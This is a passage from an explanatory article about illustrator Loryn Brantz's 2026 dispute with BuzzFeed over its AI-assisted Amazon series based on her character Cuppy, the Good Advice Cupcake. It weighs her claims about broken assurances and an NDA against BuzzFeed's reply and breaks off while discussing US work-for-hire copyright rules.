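# Loryn Brantz's dispute with BuzzFeed over the Good Advice Cupcake

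## The character, BuzzFeed and the Amazon series

American author and illustrator Loryn Brantz created Cuppy, a pink cupcake who gives blunt life advice, while she worked for the digital media company BuzzFeed. On 27 May 2026, Amazon announced that it had ordered *Cupcake & Friends*, an animated series based on Cuppy, for Prime Video. BuzzFeed Studios, the company's production arm, is making the series with generative AI. Brantz condemned the plan on Instagram the same day. In a statement reprinted in Cartoon Brew's *'Good Advice Cupcake' Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed's AI Animation Plans*, she wrote that BuzzFeed had "repeatedly assured" her that it would never do anything with Cuppy without her input. BuzzFeed answered that it owns the character, that it would have welcomed her on the project, and that she stayed out because she opposes AI in all its forms.

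### How Cuppy became a brand

Brantz trained as an animator and won two Emmy awards for her work on the children's programme *Sesame Street*. She joined BuzzFeed in 2014 and rose to creative director, according to the BuzzFeed Animation Lab staff profile *Animation Creative Director for The Good Advice Cupcake*. She had a second career as a children's author, apparently pursued mostly in the evenings. In Her Campus' *How She Got There*, an interview from about 2018, when she was a senior writer/illustrator, she described spending around 9:30 to 5:30 at BuzzFeed on comics, posts, storyboards and meetings, then going to her home office to work on her books.

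Cuppy appears to have started as an idea for a children's book. Synnistry's *Why BuzzFeed Can Legally Turn Cuppy Into an AI Series*, which relays part of an interview Brantz gave to the magazine WIRED, says that a Disney publishing imprint turned down the pitch and that Brantz then put the cupcake into her web comics. IBTimes UK's *'An Assault on Artists'*, also relaying WIRED, gives the same sequence. The oldest account is Ferguson's (2019) *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed's 'Good Advice Cupcake'*, a feature for the art school where Brantz studied. It says only that Brantz, a BuzzFeed employee, had created the cartoon "for a different project", which could mean the book or something she was doing for BuzzFeed. None of the three gives a date for the pitch, which could bear on who owns the character.

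One of the comics, which contrasted pastel drawings with rude encouragement, spread widely in 2017. Synnistry credits its success to Cuppy's insistence that people "make life their bitch". According to IBTimes UK, Brantz has called the character's tone "aggressively optimistic". She says she modelled Cuppy on her own personality.

The comic interested Zee Myers, a BuzzFeed manager who thought the company was neglecting online animation. According to Ferguson, Myers first saw the cupcake in the summer, apparently of 2017. Late that year Myers founded the BuzzFeed Animation Lab, at first as a short-term experiment inside the research and development team, as the company recounts in BuzzFeed Animation Lab's *Our Story*. In early 2018 Myers and Brantz decided to turn the cupcake into a brand, *The Good Advice Cupcake*. Cuppy was already in circulation before the Lab existed, although C21Media's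 *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character* describes the character as "developed at BuzzFeed Animation Lab". The Lab did develop the brand, with its daily posts and merchandise.

By June 2019, about 16 months after the brand's launch, Cuppy had 2.3 million followers on Instagram and 933,000 on Facebook, according to Tubefilter's *BuzzFeed's 'Good Advice Cupcake Show' To Be Facebook Watch's First Animated Series* (2019). Four months later Ferguson put the Instagram figure at 2.5 million and called Cuppy the biggest star of BuzzFeed's Media Labs. The team posted new comics, videos or answers to fans' questions every day. The clothing chain Hot Topic and BuzzFeed's own online shop sold the merchandise. In October 2019 Running Press published Brantz and Kupetsky's *Grab Life by the Balls* (2019), a 136-page gift book in which Cuppy advises readers on love,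 money, career and fitting more cheese into their diet. The publisher's note on Brantz described her in one sentence as both the creator of the Good Advice Cupcake and a member of BuzzFeed's staff.

Brantz's co-author, Kyra Kupetsky, voiced Cuppy and was the lead animator for *The Good Advice Cupcake*, according to *Character Development Lead for Chikn Nuggit*, BuzzFeed Animation Lab's profile of her. In 2020 she created *Chikn Nuggit*, a series about a magical puppy, which also became a success for the Lab.

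*The Good Advice Cupcake Show*, which began on 30 June 2019 and ran for eight episodes, was the most ambitious Cuppy production before the Amazon series. It was the first animated series on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service. Cuppy answered questions and videos from fans; in the first episode, about overly expensive gifts, she went to prison. Writers who mention "the web series" sometimes mean this show and sometimes the short videos that BuzzFeed had posted since 2018. Loryn Brantz's website dates the web series to 2017, which fits the comics better than it fits the show or the videos.

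The Webby Awards' *BuzzFeed's "The Good Advice Cupcake Show"*, an entry that BuzzFeed submitted to the internet awards, credits 23 people, all listed under BuzzFeed. Brent Sievers directed, Brantz was one of three writers, Kupetsky was one of two voice actors, and Nick Butera and Cody Walzel were the two animators. Only Brantz is credited as creator. In its 2026 statement, BuzzFeed described her as "one of the people who worked to bring Cuppy to life", which is accurate but gives her less credit than the Webby entry did.

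Brantz also hoped the character would get a television show. In her staff profile at the Animation Lab, she predicted "a hit TV show on a streaming platform!" for the Cuppy team.

### Brantz's departure

Reports conflict on when and how Brantz left BuzzFeed. IBTimes UK, citing WIRED, dates her departure to 2023, as does Shopifreaks' newsletter item *Amazon and BuzzFeed greenlight AI-animated Good Advice Cupcake series for Prime Video* (2026), which adds that she went to work for the YouTube educator Ms. Rachel. Clownfish TV's *Good Advice Cupcake creator slams BuzzFeed's Amazon MGM AI animation deal* (2026) instead reports that BuzzFeed laid her off in January 2024 along with much of the Animation Lab, and cancelled *The Good Advice Cupcake* in the same round of cuts.

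The evidence slightly favours 2023 as the year Brantz left. Shopifreaks seems to draw on the same WIRED interview as IBTimes UK, so the two probably count as one source. Clownfish TV cites Brantz's personal site among its sources for the date, but the biography there now gives no leaving date. The Animation Lab's page has a staff list that omits Brantz, alongside audience statistics that BuzzFeed last updated on 14 December 2023. If the list is as old as the statistics, it rules out January 2024, but BuzzFeed may well have edited the list later. On either account, Brantz left more than two years before Amazon announced its order.

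The end of the series is just as unclear. In May 2024, four months after the supposed cancellation, BuzzFeed was still advertising the Good Advice Cupcake as one of the Lab's hit channels, in an announcement carried by Animation Magazine's *Buzzfeed Studios Animation Lab Announces New Series & Shorts* (2024). By 2026, according to IBTimes UK, a company spokesperson had described it to WIRED as "a dormant library series".

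### Amazon's announcement

Amazon presented the new series at AI on the Lot, an industry event at Culver Studios in Los Angeles. Its film and television business, Amazon MGM Studios, and its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, were behind the series. Together they launched the GenAI Creators' Fund, which gives filmmakers, online creators and technology start-ups money and access to AI tools. Some of the money goes to grants for short films and proofs of concept from people who have built large online audiences without professional production tools. Start-ups can test their technology on real productions with help from the two businesses. Amazon has not disclosed the size of the grants, according to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*.

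The fund's first three orders were animated series. *Punky Duck* came from Jorge R. Gutierrez, director of the animated film *The Book of Life*. *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, about a band of K-pop musicians who travel through space, came from Albie Hecht of the children's media company pocket.watch. Amazon's one-sentence summary of *Cupcake & Friends*, as reproduced by the website TV Series Finale, describes "a relatable cupcake and her friends" who face the challenges of a sleepover, and does not mention the swearing or the life advice.

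The text also doesn't mention Brantz, Cuppy or the title *The Good Advice Cupcake*. Amazon credited a person, Hecht or Gutierrez, as creator of each of the other two series, but the credit for the cupcake series reads "Created by BuzzFeed Studios". BuzzFeed made the connection clear in its reply to Brantz, where it discussed the project as a Cuppy project throughout.

All three series were to be made on Project Nara, Amazon MGM Studios' AI production platform. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* describes a shared online workspace where teams can generate, edit and comment on video and track progress in real time, for both live action and animation. Only Amazon MGM Studios and creators selected by the fund may use it. The Decoder adds that Nara connects AI models from Amazon and other companies to software animators already use, such as Blender and Adobe's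 programs. Albert Cheng, who runs AI Studios at Amazon MGM, presented this as an answer to creators' common complaint that "AI will not do what you want it to do", a remark quoted in The Express Tribune's *Amazon announces three AI generated animated series using GenAI*.

It is unclear how much of *Cupcake & Friends* software will generate and how much people will draw. BuzzFeed told Cartoon Brew that humans would develop the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a "creation tool" to help. But Nara can generate video outright, and Amazon promotes it partly for its speed. The Express Tribune reported that each project had five weeks to finish a pilot episode, so that Amazon could show how much faster AI-assisted production can be. Five weeks is very little time to animate a television pilot by hand. The schedule doesn't contradict BuzzFeed's description, but it suggests that AI would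 do much more than clean up drawings. The Decoder reported that all three series were already in production, but Amazon gave no release dates.

### What BuzzFeed may have given Amazon

Press accounts differ on the kind of deal BuzzFeed made. Synnistry and IBTimes UK write that it licensed the character, while The A.V. Club reports in *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* that it sold the show. These are legally different transactions. Copyright is the exclusive right, for a limited term, to copy, publish, perform and adapt an original creative work. Under a licence, the owner lets someone else use the work but keeps the rights, whereas an assignment is a signed transfer of ownership of rights. A series that grows out of a comic is a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, and making one generally requires permission from whoever owns the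 copyright in the original.

Amazon's announcement contains no contract terms, so "licensed" and "sold" are both journalists' descriptions. A licence seems more likely, because BuzzFeed Studios is producing the series itself and BuzzFeed still described Cuppy after the announcement as intellectual property "that it owns". BuzzFeed would itself need an assignment of copyright from Brantz, or at least a licence broad enough to cover a new series, only if she originally owned the copyright in Cuppy.

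### The sale of control

BuzzFeed changed hands in the same week. Jonah Peretti had co-founded the company in 2006 and run it ever since. On 11 May 2026, BuzzFeed agreed to sell a controlling stake to Allen Family Digital, a firm belonging to the family office of Byron Allen, who owns television stations and The Weather Channel. The price was $120 million for 40 million new shares, at $3.00 each. According to the press release on the completed sale, $20 million was in cash and the rest was a promissory note due in five years at 5 per cent interest (BuzzFeed, 2026).

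Accounts of the sale often misstate the size of the stake and the closing date. TheWrap's *Byron Allen Buys $120 Million Majority Stake in BuzzFeed, Will Become CEO* (2026) gives the stake as about 52 per cent, which the parties expected at signing, and that figure is still repeated. BuzzFeed's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, records that Allen's firm ended up with about 51 per cent of the votes and that the sale closed on 26 May. BuzzFeed announced the completion on 27 May, the day of Amazon's event.

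BuzzFeed needed the money. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $31.6 million, down 12.4 per cent on the year before, and in March Nasdaq had warned it that its shares had traded below the required minimum of $1 for 30 consecutive business days. It repaid $12.5 million of debt from Allen's cash, leaving $32.5 million outstanding. BuzzFeed (2026) reported that Allen's firm agreed in June to buy another 4 million shares at the market price of $1.44, less than half what it had paid in May. A company in that position has an obvious reason to revive a well-known character it isn't using. The new management also wanted to use more AI. Allen announced that BuzzFeed would use it to compete with YouTube as a free streaming service, with animation among the output of BuzzFeed Studios.

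Allen's firm bought shares in BuzzFeed. A sale of shares does not transfer a company's property, so the purchase left BuzzFeed with whatever rights it had in Cuppy before 26 May.

When the sale closed, Allen became chairman and chief executive, and Peretti moved to a new post as president of BuzzFeed AI. Many accounts of the dispute, including Synnistry's, still call Peretti the chief executive. Brantz does too, saying she "pleaded with the CEO Jonah Peretti directly" after someone tipped her off that talks were under way. Her use of the title is almost certainly right, since she places that conversation early in the talks, when Peretti was still running the company. He had stopped being chief executive a day before she posted her statement.

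## What Brantz says BuzzFeed did

Brantz made her case in an Instagram statement of fewer than 200 words, which she directed at BuzzFeed and in which she named one person, Peretti. IBTimes UK presents her as accusing Amazon too. The statement doesn't name Amazon, though Amazon may be the "AI platform" to which she says BuzzFeed gave her character. She also says BuzzFeed continually took advantage of her and lied to her while she worked there, but the only examples she gives concern Cuppy.

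### The assurances

In her statement, which Cartoon Brew reprinted, Brantz says people at BuzzFeed repeatedly told her the company would never do anything with Cuppy without her input. She doesn't identify them, date the conversations or quote any written assurances. IBTimes UK describes the assurances as covering what would happen to her work after she left. That makes sense, because as creative director she would have had a say in Cuppy anyway, so the promise would have mattered most after she left.

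She adds that BuzzFeed "offered me no legal options, insisting that I would never need them". She doesn't say what the options would have been, but most likely she means a written agreement, such as a clause requiring BuzzFeed to consult her about new Cuppy productions. Her wording suggests that somebody raised the subject and BuzzFeed asked her to trust it. If so, BuzzFeed used its promise as a reason not to put anything in writing, which is worse than forgetting to do so. This is the most damaging thing she alleges, and it explains why an experienced author would rely on the company's word. It also means that she probably has no signed document. Whether unwritten assurances legally bind BuzzFeed is a separate question.

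Brantz writes that BuzzFeed gave these assurances "in good faith", which is hard to reconcile with the charge of lying. If a manager sincerely promised to leave Cuppy alone and the company changed its mind years later when it was short of money, BuzzFeed broke a promise but didn't lie. Brantz may only have meant that she took the assurances in good faith. Either way, she says BuzzFeed did what it had told her it wouldn't do.

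The only evidence for the assurances so far is Brantz's own account. In its reply to Cartoon Brew, BuzzFeed neither confirmed nor denied them, although it described other conversations with her in some detail. Her claim to have created Cuppy is much better documented, since BuzzFeed named her as the creator on BuzzFeed Animation Lab's website and in its Webby entry years before the dispute.

### From the leak to the announcement

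In its introduction, Cartoon Brew says Brantz learned about the series on Wednesday 27 May, the day Amazon announced it. In her own statement, Brantz says she heard about it "early on", while talks were still under way. The accounts can both be true if she already knew about the talks and learned on 27 May that the deal had gone through.

She gives no date for the leak. Gutierrez told reporters that his own series, *Punky Duck*, took two months from first pitch to order. If the cupcake series moved at a similar speed, the talks would have started around March 2026, but that is a guess based on a different project.

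In the statement, Brantz says "somebody" leaked the news. Synnistry, relaying WIRED, gives a fuller account in which rumours were going round the industry and writers approached her about writing Cuppy scripts. If writers were already discussing scripts, the project had probably gone some way past a first conversation with Amazon, and Brantz was hearing about it from people outside BuzzFeed. The writers could confirm her account, but Synnistry doesn't name them.

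Brantz then went to Peretti and "pleaded" with him not to go ahead. She says he responded by trying to talk her into signing an NDA, a contract to keep information secret. She refused. BuzzFeed also says it discussed the project with her before Amazon announced the series, but its account of what each side said differs from hers. Brantz published her statement after the announcement.

BuzzFeed never came to her first in this sequence. She had to find out about the talks and then ask. She believed that the company would do nothing without her input, so this was arguably already a breach, whatever Peretti later offered.

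### What an NDA would have cost her

The NDA claim also rests on Brantz's word alone. Synnistry reports that Peretti refused to share any details unless she signed. IBTimes UK reports, more vaguely, that she could get only limited information unless she agreed to strict conditions, and adds that BuzzFeed had not directly responded. Both outlets relay WIRED, so they don't independently confirm the claim. An email or a draft of the agreement would settle the point.

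The A.V. Club interpreted the NDA request as an attempt to silence her. But television companies routinely ask people to sign NDAs before discussing an unannounced series, and Amazon may have required BuzzFeed to request one here. Peretti could have had that reason and still have been glad to keep her quiet.

The NDA's effect would have depended on its terms, which neither side has published. A typical NDA would have stopped Brantz from repeating what Peretti told her, and perhaps from revealing that talks were taking place. It would normally have stopped covering a fact once Amazon made it public, so she could probably still have condemned the series on 27 May. But she would have had to leave out much of what she knew about how it came about, and she couldn't have warned other artists or rallied fans while BuzzFeed was still negotiating. NDAs often exempt what the signer already knows, but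 she might still have had to prove which facts came from the leak and which from Peretti, and risked a lawsuit if she got it wrong.

Kupetsky, a former colleague who voiced Cuppy and created *Chikn Nuggit*, had run into this problem a few months earlier. On 5 March 2026 she announced that she was quitting her show because BuzzFeed was going to require its main character "to be fed into AI for a project", according to The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026). In a follow-up post quoted by Clownfish TV, she described it as a project "that none of us can talk about because of NDA". She couldn't tell fans what the project was or who else was involved, but she could still object publicly, and her protest led BuzzFeed to withdraw *Chikn Nuggit* from the project within days.

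Clownfish TV suggests that Kupetsky's mystery project and the Amazon deal are connected. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that they are the same. Kupetsky's posts support Brantz more modestly, by showing that BuzzFeed was relying on NDAs for AI work that spring and was prepared to use a character in such work over its creator's objections. The posts don't establish what BuzzFeed had promised Brantz.

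Refusing to sign also left Brantz without the details she needed to comment usefully on the scripts, the design or how much of the animation would be generated by software. By her account, BuzzFeed had promised to seek her input without requiring secrecy, but it was now asking her to agree to secrecy before she could give any.

### A promise, her consent and the use of AI

Brantz makes three complaints, which coverage of the dispute tends to merge: that BuzzFeed broke a promise, that it used Cuppy without her consent, and that it is using AI at all. For example, she called for a boycott of "any AI-produced or adjacent animation", but Clownfish TV reports that she called for a boycott only of AI-produced animation "that uses creators' work without permission".

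The complaint about the promise depends on what "input" means. If it means only that BuzzFeed would hear her out before deciding, BuzzFeed could argue that it kept its word, since she told Peretti not to do it and he listened, though late. It could also mean that nothing would happen unless she took part, which would have given her something close to a veto. The Shopifreaks newsletter paraphrases the promise in this stronger form, as one not to continue with the property without her "involvement", but a paraphrase is poor evidence of what anyone said.

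On her website, Loryn Brantz complains that her series was used in 2026 "without her consent". This goes further than complaining that she had no input, because consent includes the power to refuse. She doesn't say that BuzzFeed ever promised to ask for it. She thinks her consent should count because Cuppy's personality, she says, is her own. She writes that she created the character "as a microphone to spread love and positivity", and in the interview relayed by Synnistry, she calls Cuppy "a way for me to yell motivational advice at people". A new series would therefore use a character through whom she had spoken as herself to deliver words written by other people or generated by a machine. IBTimes UK reports that she thinks the reworking distorts what she intended. Amazon's summary gives her some grounds for concern, since it describes a sleepover and doesn't mention life advice.

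No document can prove that Cuppy has Brantz's personality, though a colleague quoted on her BuzzFeed Animation Lab profile describes a similar one, crediting her with "a heart of gold and a special wit". But other people had been speaking for Cuppy for years. Kupetsky supplied the voice, and Brantz was one of three writers on the Facebook show. She seems to have shared the character willingly, since another colleague on the same page praises her for giving animators "a ton of creative freedom". So "soulless AI puppet" can't be a complaint about sharing Cuppy with others. "Puppet" fits a character that other people control without her, and "soulless" refers to the software.

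Her objection to AI doesn't depend on Cuppy. In a later response to BuzzFeed, reported by C21Media, she argued that human thought and human hands go into every part of animation, and that technology companies want to "automate and monetise every aspect of our existence". She also defended production assistants, who she said often learn enough on the job to become "master storytellers". This is a better argument than the general complaint about automation. If software takes over the routine work, a studio may save money now but later have fewer people trained to direct and write. BuzzFeed's assurance that people will do the creative work doesn't answer this argument, since the jobs she is worried about are the ones a company would be least likely to call creative.

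If BuzzFeed had hired animators to draw the series by hand but still left Brantz out, she would have had no AI to object to, but she could still have complained that BuzzFeed broke a promise and used Cuppy without her consent. She would have had less reason to call it "an assault on artists everywhere", because artists would have had the work. If BuzzFeed had put her in charge of a hand-drawn series, it is hard to see what she would have objected to, since she had once predicted that Cuppy would have a hit streaming show.

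If BuzzFeed had asked Brantz at the start, without an NDA, what she thought of an AI-assisted series, it would have kept a promise to seek her input, at least in the narrower sense. She would almost certainly have said no. If BuzzFeed had then gone ahead, it would still have lacked her consent, and she would still have opposed the technology. Gutierrez pitched *Punky Duck* himself and wants to make it with AI, so that series has no absent creator to wrong, but Brantz's boycott covers it too.

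Brantz therefore objects both to how BuzzFeed treated her and to the use of AI, which she would reject however well the company had treated her. Probably no consultation could have led to an AI series that she accepted. That doesn't excuse BuzzFeed if it made the promise, but an apology and a job offer would be unlikely to satisfy her while AI remained part of the production.

### What she wants

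In the statement, Brantz asks only that the public boycott BuzzFeed and AI animation. She doesn't ask for money, a credit or the return of the character. She wanted Peretti to keep BuzzFeed from making the series.

Brantz has since begun working to protect other artists through legislation called the Human Creativity Protection Act, or Cuppy's Law, according to her website. The page is undated and gives no provisions, so it is unclear whether the law would restrict AI, give creators rights over characters they made as employees, or do both. The difference matters because a ban on AI-generated animation would still have let BuzzFeed make a hand-drawn series without her, while a right of consent would not affect *Punky Duck*.

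IBTimes UK and Synnistry, both citing WIRED, report that Brantz was considering her legal options but was not feeling "as optimistic as usual". Neither outlet specifies what legal claim she had in mind.

Brantz may not have been claiming to own Cuppy, though she writes of "my character" and says that BuzzFeed has "taken" it, which could sound like an accusation of theft. She says in the Instagram statement that she created the character, and on her website that she created the web series, but she doesn't say in either place, or in her later response to BuzzFeed, that she owns the copyright. She also complains of having no "legal options", and someone who believed she held the copyright would think she had a strong one. Her campaign for a new law suggests that she doesn't expect the present one to protect her. None of this settles who owns the character, since Brantz wouldn't lose any copyright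 she holds by leaving it out of an Instagram post.

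## What BuzzFeed answers

BuzzFeed replied to Brantz in a statement about as long as hers, which it sent to Cartoon Brew after the site had published hers. Cartoon Brew and C21Media both attribute the reply to the company, but other outlets attribute parts of it to Peretti. Synnistry credits him with the line about BuzzFeed's right to develop "IP that it owns", and IBTimes UK credits him with the reassurances about human creativity. He may have put his name to the text for one outlet and not for another. The version in Cartoon Brew is unsigned and uses "we" throughout, so it is safer to treat it as BuzzFeed's. The authorship matters a little because Brantz accuses Peretti personally over the NDA, and if he wrote the reply, he chose not to answer her on that point.

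### The case for making the series

BuzzFeed's case starts with ownership. A company that owns a character can normally make new stories about it without asking the people who worked on earlier ones, and most studios would struggle to operate otherwise. Whether BuzzFeed owns Cuppy is a legal question, but it acted as the owner for years, selling the merchandise and making the Facebook show. Brantz helped it do this as the brand's creative director.

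BuzzFeed also says Brantz was one of several people who brought Cuppy to life, and that she did so "while employed full time at BuzzFeed". The others' work is a good argument against letting her stop a new series by herself, because her wishes would then count for more than those of everyone else who made Cuppy popular. The Webby Awards entry for the Facebook show alone credits 22 people besides her. But BuzzFeed doesn't claim that any of these people support the new series or are working on it. Less than three months earlier, Kupetsky, who did as much for Cuppy as anyone except Brantz, had fought to keep her own character out of a BuzzFeed AI project.

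BuzzFeed adds that it wanted Brantz on the project. Cartoon Brew's introduction to the statement reports that the company had invited her and she had declined. BuzzFeed itself says only that it "would have loved" for her to be involved, but that she made her opposition to AI clear and it "respected that she did not want to be involved as a result". That could describe a firm job offer, or a conversation in which she objected so strongly that nobody made one. An offer to run the show would have been worth much more to her than an offer to consult on finished scripts, but BuzzFeed doesn't say what she would have done on the series, what it would have paid her, or whether she could have changed anything she disliked.

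BuzzFeed's statement ends with its most forceful point, that Brantz's "personal opposition to AI" cannot determine what BuzzFeed does with its property or deprive "the many other talented creators" on the project of their work. This is hard to fault as an answer to someone who rejects AI animation on principle, because other artists disagree with her about the technology and would lose a job if she got her way. However, BuzzFeed hasn't named them, and Amazon credits the series to BuzzFeed Studios rather than to any person. The argument also doesn't address her separate complaint about a broken promise.

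BuzzFeed's last argument is that nobody was using the character. IBTimes UK, citing WIRED, quotes a spokesperson as "excited to use new technology to bring a dormant library series off the shelf". This argument probably explains the deal better than anything in the longer statement. BuzzFeed was short of money, and Amazon's fund paid for projects made with AI. A hand-drawn revival may never have been on offer. If so, the company was choosing between an AI-assisted series and none, and Brantz would presumably have preferred none. For BuzzFeed, that would have meant letting a character with millions of followers earn little or nothing because a former employee disliked the only available way to revive her.

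### How much people will do

BuzzFeed says people will develop the writing, storytelling and animation. It also says that Amazon MGM Studios shares its commitment to human creativity, and Amazon uses the same language. Amazon's Albert Cheng told Variety on the day of the announcement, "The most important thing to remember is, we're human-centric," a remark The A.V. Club quoted with open contempt. In its press release, reproduced in TV Series Finale's *Cupcake & Friends, Love, Diana Music Hunters, Punky Duck*, Amazon says "human creativity leads, and AI supports".

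Cheng had been more specific in March. In Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), he promised that Amazon would always use human writers, actors, directors and heads of department, because US copyright protects only what people create and Amazon needs "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" if it wants to own the result. Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* reports that Project Nara tracks what people contribute for the same reason. This commercial motive makes the promise more believable than the slogans do, since Amazon would lose money by breaking it.

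But the promise is mostly about which jobs people will hold, not how many people will hold them. According to Creative Tech Orbit, Cheng also argued at the launch event that AI would allow more projects with "leaner crews", and he had told Axios that Amazon could make five films for roughly the usual cost of one. A series could have a human writer, director and head of animation and still employ far fewer animators than a hand-drawn show.

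Amazon is also less definite than BuzzFeed about animation. Amazon's *How Animated Short Flicker Came to Life*, an article about a film by one of its in-house teams, lists writing, design, performance, direction and cinematography as the work that people lead, but doesn't include animation. The film's director, Cris Fudge, says in the article that only "a seasoned animator" can judge the quality of "an AI motion output", which suggests that the animator directs and corrects movement produced by software. BuzzFeed could call that animation "developed by humans", but many animators would disagree.

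The same article gives the best available picture of how such a production might work. The *Flicker* team made key art, character models, props and sets by hand, then used the images to fine-tune AI models, which means training existing models further on a small set of examples. The team expected this to produce the film's visuals very quickly. Instead, the output kept drifting from the designs, and the artists spent more and more time cleaning up mistakes until an Amazon scientist found a way to link the poses of the 3D characters to what the models generated. People did a great deal of work on *Flicker*, and the software also generated much of what viewers see.

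If BuzzFeed and Amazon make the Cuppy series in a similar way, the obvious material for fine-tuning is the existing Cuppy artwork, much of it by Brantz. Creative Bloq's *KPop Demon Hunters fans are fuming over Amazon's AI animation mockbuster* (2026) reports that she thinks the series was generated from her character design. Neither company has confirmed or denied this. According to Creative Bloq, Amazon trained its own models for Nara on intellectual property that Amazon MGM Studios already had. The original training data therefore probably didn't include Cuppy, but a production team could still fine-tune a model on old Cuppy drawings or give it a few as reference images. It would be odd if they used none, because the lead character has to look like Cuppy and artists would otherwise have to redraw her from scratch.

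Neither BuzzFeed nor Amazon has said how many people are working on the series or which steps the software carries out. Amazon's general descriptions of the fund cover many kinds of work. Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects* lists previsualization (rough versions of scenes, made for planning), the generation of assets such as characters and backgrounds, and "production workflows", which is a very broad term. An executive at Amazon Web Services told TheWrap that Nara would help bring AI to the whole process, "from concept to screen". The executive was promoting the platform, not describing this series, but the claim is hard to reconcile with BuzzFeed's more modest phrase, "creation tool".

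BuzzFeed's later use of its phrase about human creativity shows how little the phrase guarantees. In its results for the second quarter, BuzzFeed (2026) quoted Peretti on new AI-supported tools that "keep human creativity at the core". On a call that day, Allen told investors that the company had cut about 35 per cent of its workforce the week before, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Buzzfeed Inc Earnings Call* (2026). The cuts were meant to stop BuzzFeed's losses, and neither man linked them to the Amazon series or mentioned the series at all. Still, the company evidently sees no conflict between keeping human creativity at the core and cutting that many jobs.

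### The comparison with Disney

BuzzFeed says it told Brantz that using AI on the series was like Walt Disney adopting Xerox technology "to make 'inbetweening' easier". In hand-drawn animation, a senior animator draws the key poses of a movement, and assistants called in-betweeners draw the frames that connect them. In remarks published by C21Media, Brantz answered that the Xerox machines "just transferred the animated lines, so they didn't need to draw everything twice", and that in-betweeners are human artists. She said she found the explanation offensive coming from somebody who had never worked in animation.

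She is right about the machines. Until the late 1950s, inkers in Disney's ink and paint department traced each finished pencil drawing by hand onto a transparent sheet called a cel. Painters then coloured the back of the cel, and a camera operator photographed it against a background. Tracing was slow and expensive. *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) had cost about $6 million and lost money on its first release, and the studio badly needed a cheaper method. Ub Iwerks, who ran its technical development, adapted Xerox equipment to copy the pencil drawings straight onto cels. Disney tried the process on parts of *Sleeping Beauty*, then used it for the short film *Goliath II* (1960) and for a whole feature, *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961).

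Disney's in-betweeners kept drawing the frames between key poses after the studio adopted xerography. The strongest point in favor of BuzzFeed's version is that copying let Disney reuse drawings, turning a few animated puppies into a crowd and reducing the number of drawings the film needed. An AI video model can produce poses that nobody has drawn, which the xerography machine could not. If the software on *Cupcake & Friends* fills in the frames between key poses, it will be doing work that xerography left to people.

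BuzzFeed would have a much better comparison if it used AI only to clean up lines or colour them in. It might also point out that Walt Disney disliked the scratchy outlines in *Dalmatians*, yet the film was a hit and the studio kept using xerography for nearly three decades. Artists and audiences get used to new tools. Some of Disney's animators preferred the new process because their own pencil lines reached the screen without an inker smoothing them.

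Brantz's reply also omits that the people who "drew everything twice" were inkers, most of them women, whose craft took years to learn. Disney needed very few of them once it had the machines. This is where the comparison with AI is most accurate and least helpful to BuzzFeed. Xerography saved the studio money by removing a skilled job, and critics of the Amazon series expect AI to do the same to several jobs at once.

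### Two accounts of the talks

Both sides agree that they discussed the project before Amazon announced it and that Brantz opposed it. Her complaint about the Disney lecture also confirms that BuzzFeed explained its approach to AI to her. Otherwise, the two accounts mostly cover different things.

| | Brantz | BuzzFeed |
|---|---|---|
| How the conversation started | Somebody leaked the news and she went to Peretti | Doesn't say |
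| What BuzzFeed told her | Peretti pressed her to sign an NDA; somebody compared AI to Disney's Xerox machines | People would lead the creative work, with AI as a tool; no mention of an NDA |
| What she replied | She pleaded with Peretti to stop and refused to sign | She opposed AI in all its forms and didn't want to be involved |
| Earlier assurances | BuzzFeed repeatedly promised to do nothing with Cuppy without her input | Doesn't mention them |

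Brantz never signed the NDA, yet she heard the Disney comparison, so BuzzFeed must have told her something about its plans without one. Synnistry's version, in which Peretti refused to share any details, is therefore probably too strong, and IBTimes UK's "limited information" fits better. BuzzFeed may have given her a general pitch about people and AI and withheld the scripts, the budget and Amazon's terms until she signed. That would reconcile the accounts, because BuzzFeed could truthfully say it had explained the project even if it had told Brantz very little.

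Brantz and BuzzFeed disagree about why she isn't involved. BuzzFeed gives her opposition to AI as the only reason. Brantz called its statement "very misleading and with little context", but she didn't deny opposing AI in the remarks C21Media published. BuzzFeed is probably right that her opposition would have kept her from taking any role in the series. But it hasn't said when it first contacted her. If the leak reached her first, the company may have wanted her involved only because she had found out.

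BuzzFeed's failure to address the assurances is more serious, because it was replying to a statement that had made them public. It also did not address Brantz's claim that it had discouraged her from seeking legal protection.

BuzzFeed's silence about the alleged assurances is modest evidence that somebody there told Brantz something of the kind. A flat denial would have been short and very useful, and a company confident that nobody had made such a promise had good reason to issue one. But the silence may have an innocent explanation. Any managers who gave the assurances may have left long ago, and the people drafting the reply may not have known what those managers had said. A lawyer would probably have advised against discussing the subject with a former employee who might sue. The silence also doesn't show exactly what Brantz was told, which would determine whether BuzzFeed had to consult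 her or give her a veto.

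## Whether BuzzFeed owns Cuppy

BuzzFeed probably owns Cuppy, but nobody has published a document that proves it. Most coverage treats the question as settled. IBTimes UK writes that the rights "remained with BuzzFeed" after Brantz left, but gives no reason. Synnistry's reason is that anything an employee creates during employment automatically belongs to the employer. Under US law, however, an employer automatically owns only what its employees create as part of their jobs, and Cuppy may have begun as Brantz's pitch for a children's book. Ownership may therefore depend on when she first drew the character and for whom.

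### Work made for hire

The person who makes a drawing is normally its author and owns the copyright as soon as the drawing exists. Works made for hire are an exception. Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, they include anything an employee prepares "within the scope of his or her employment". Under section 201(b), the employer counts as the author of such a work and owns the copyright without any transfer from the employee, unless both sides have signed a document to the contrary. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Work Made for Hire*, work commissioned from an outsider can also qualify, but only for certain uses and only if both parties agree to it in a signed document.

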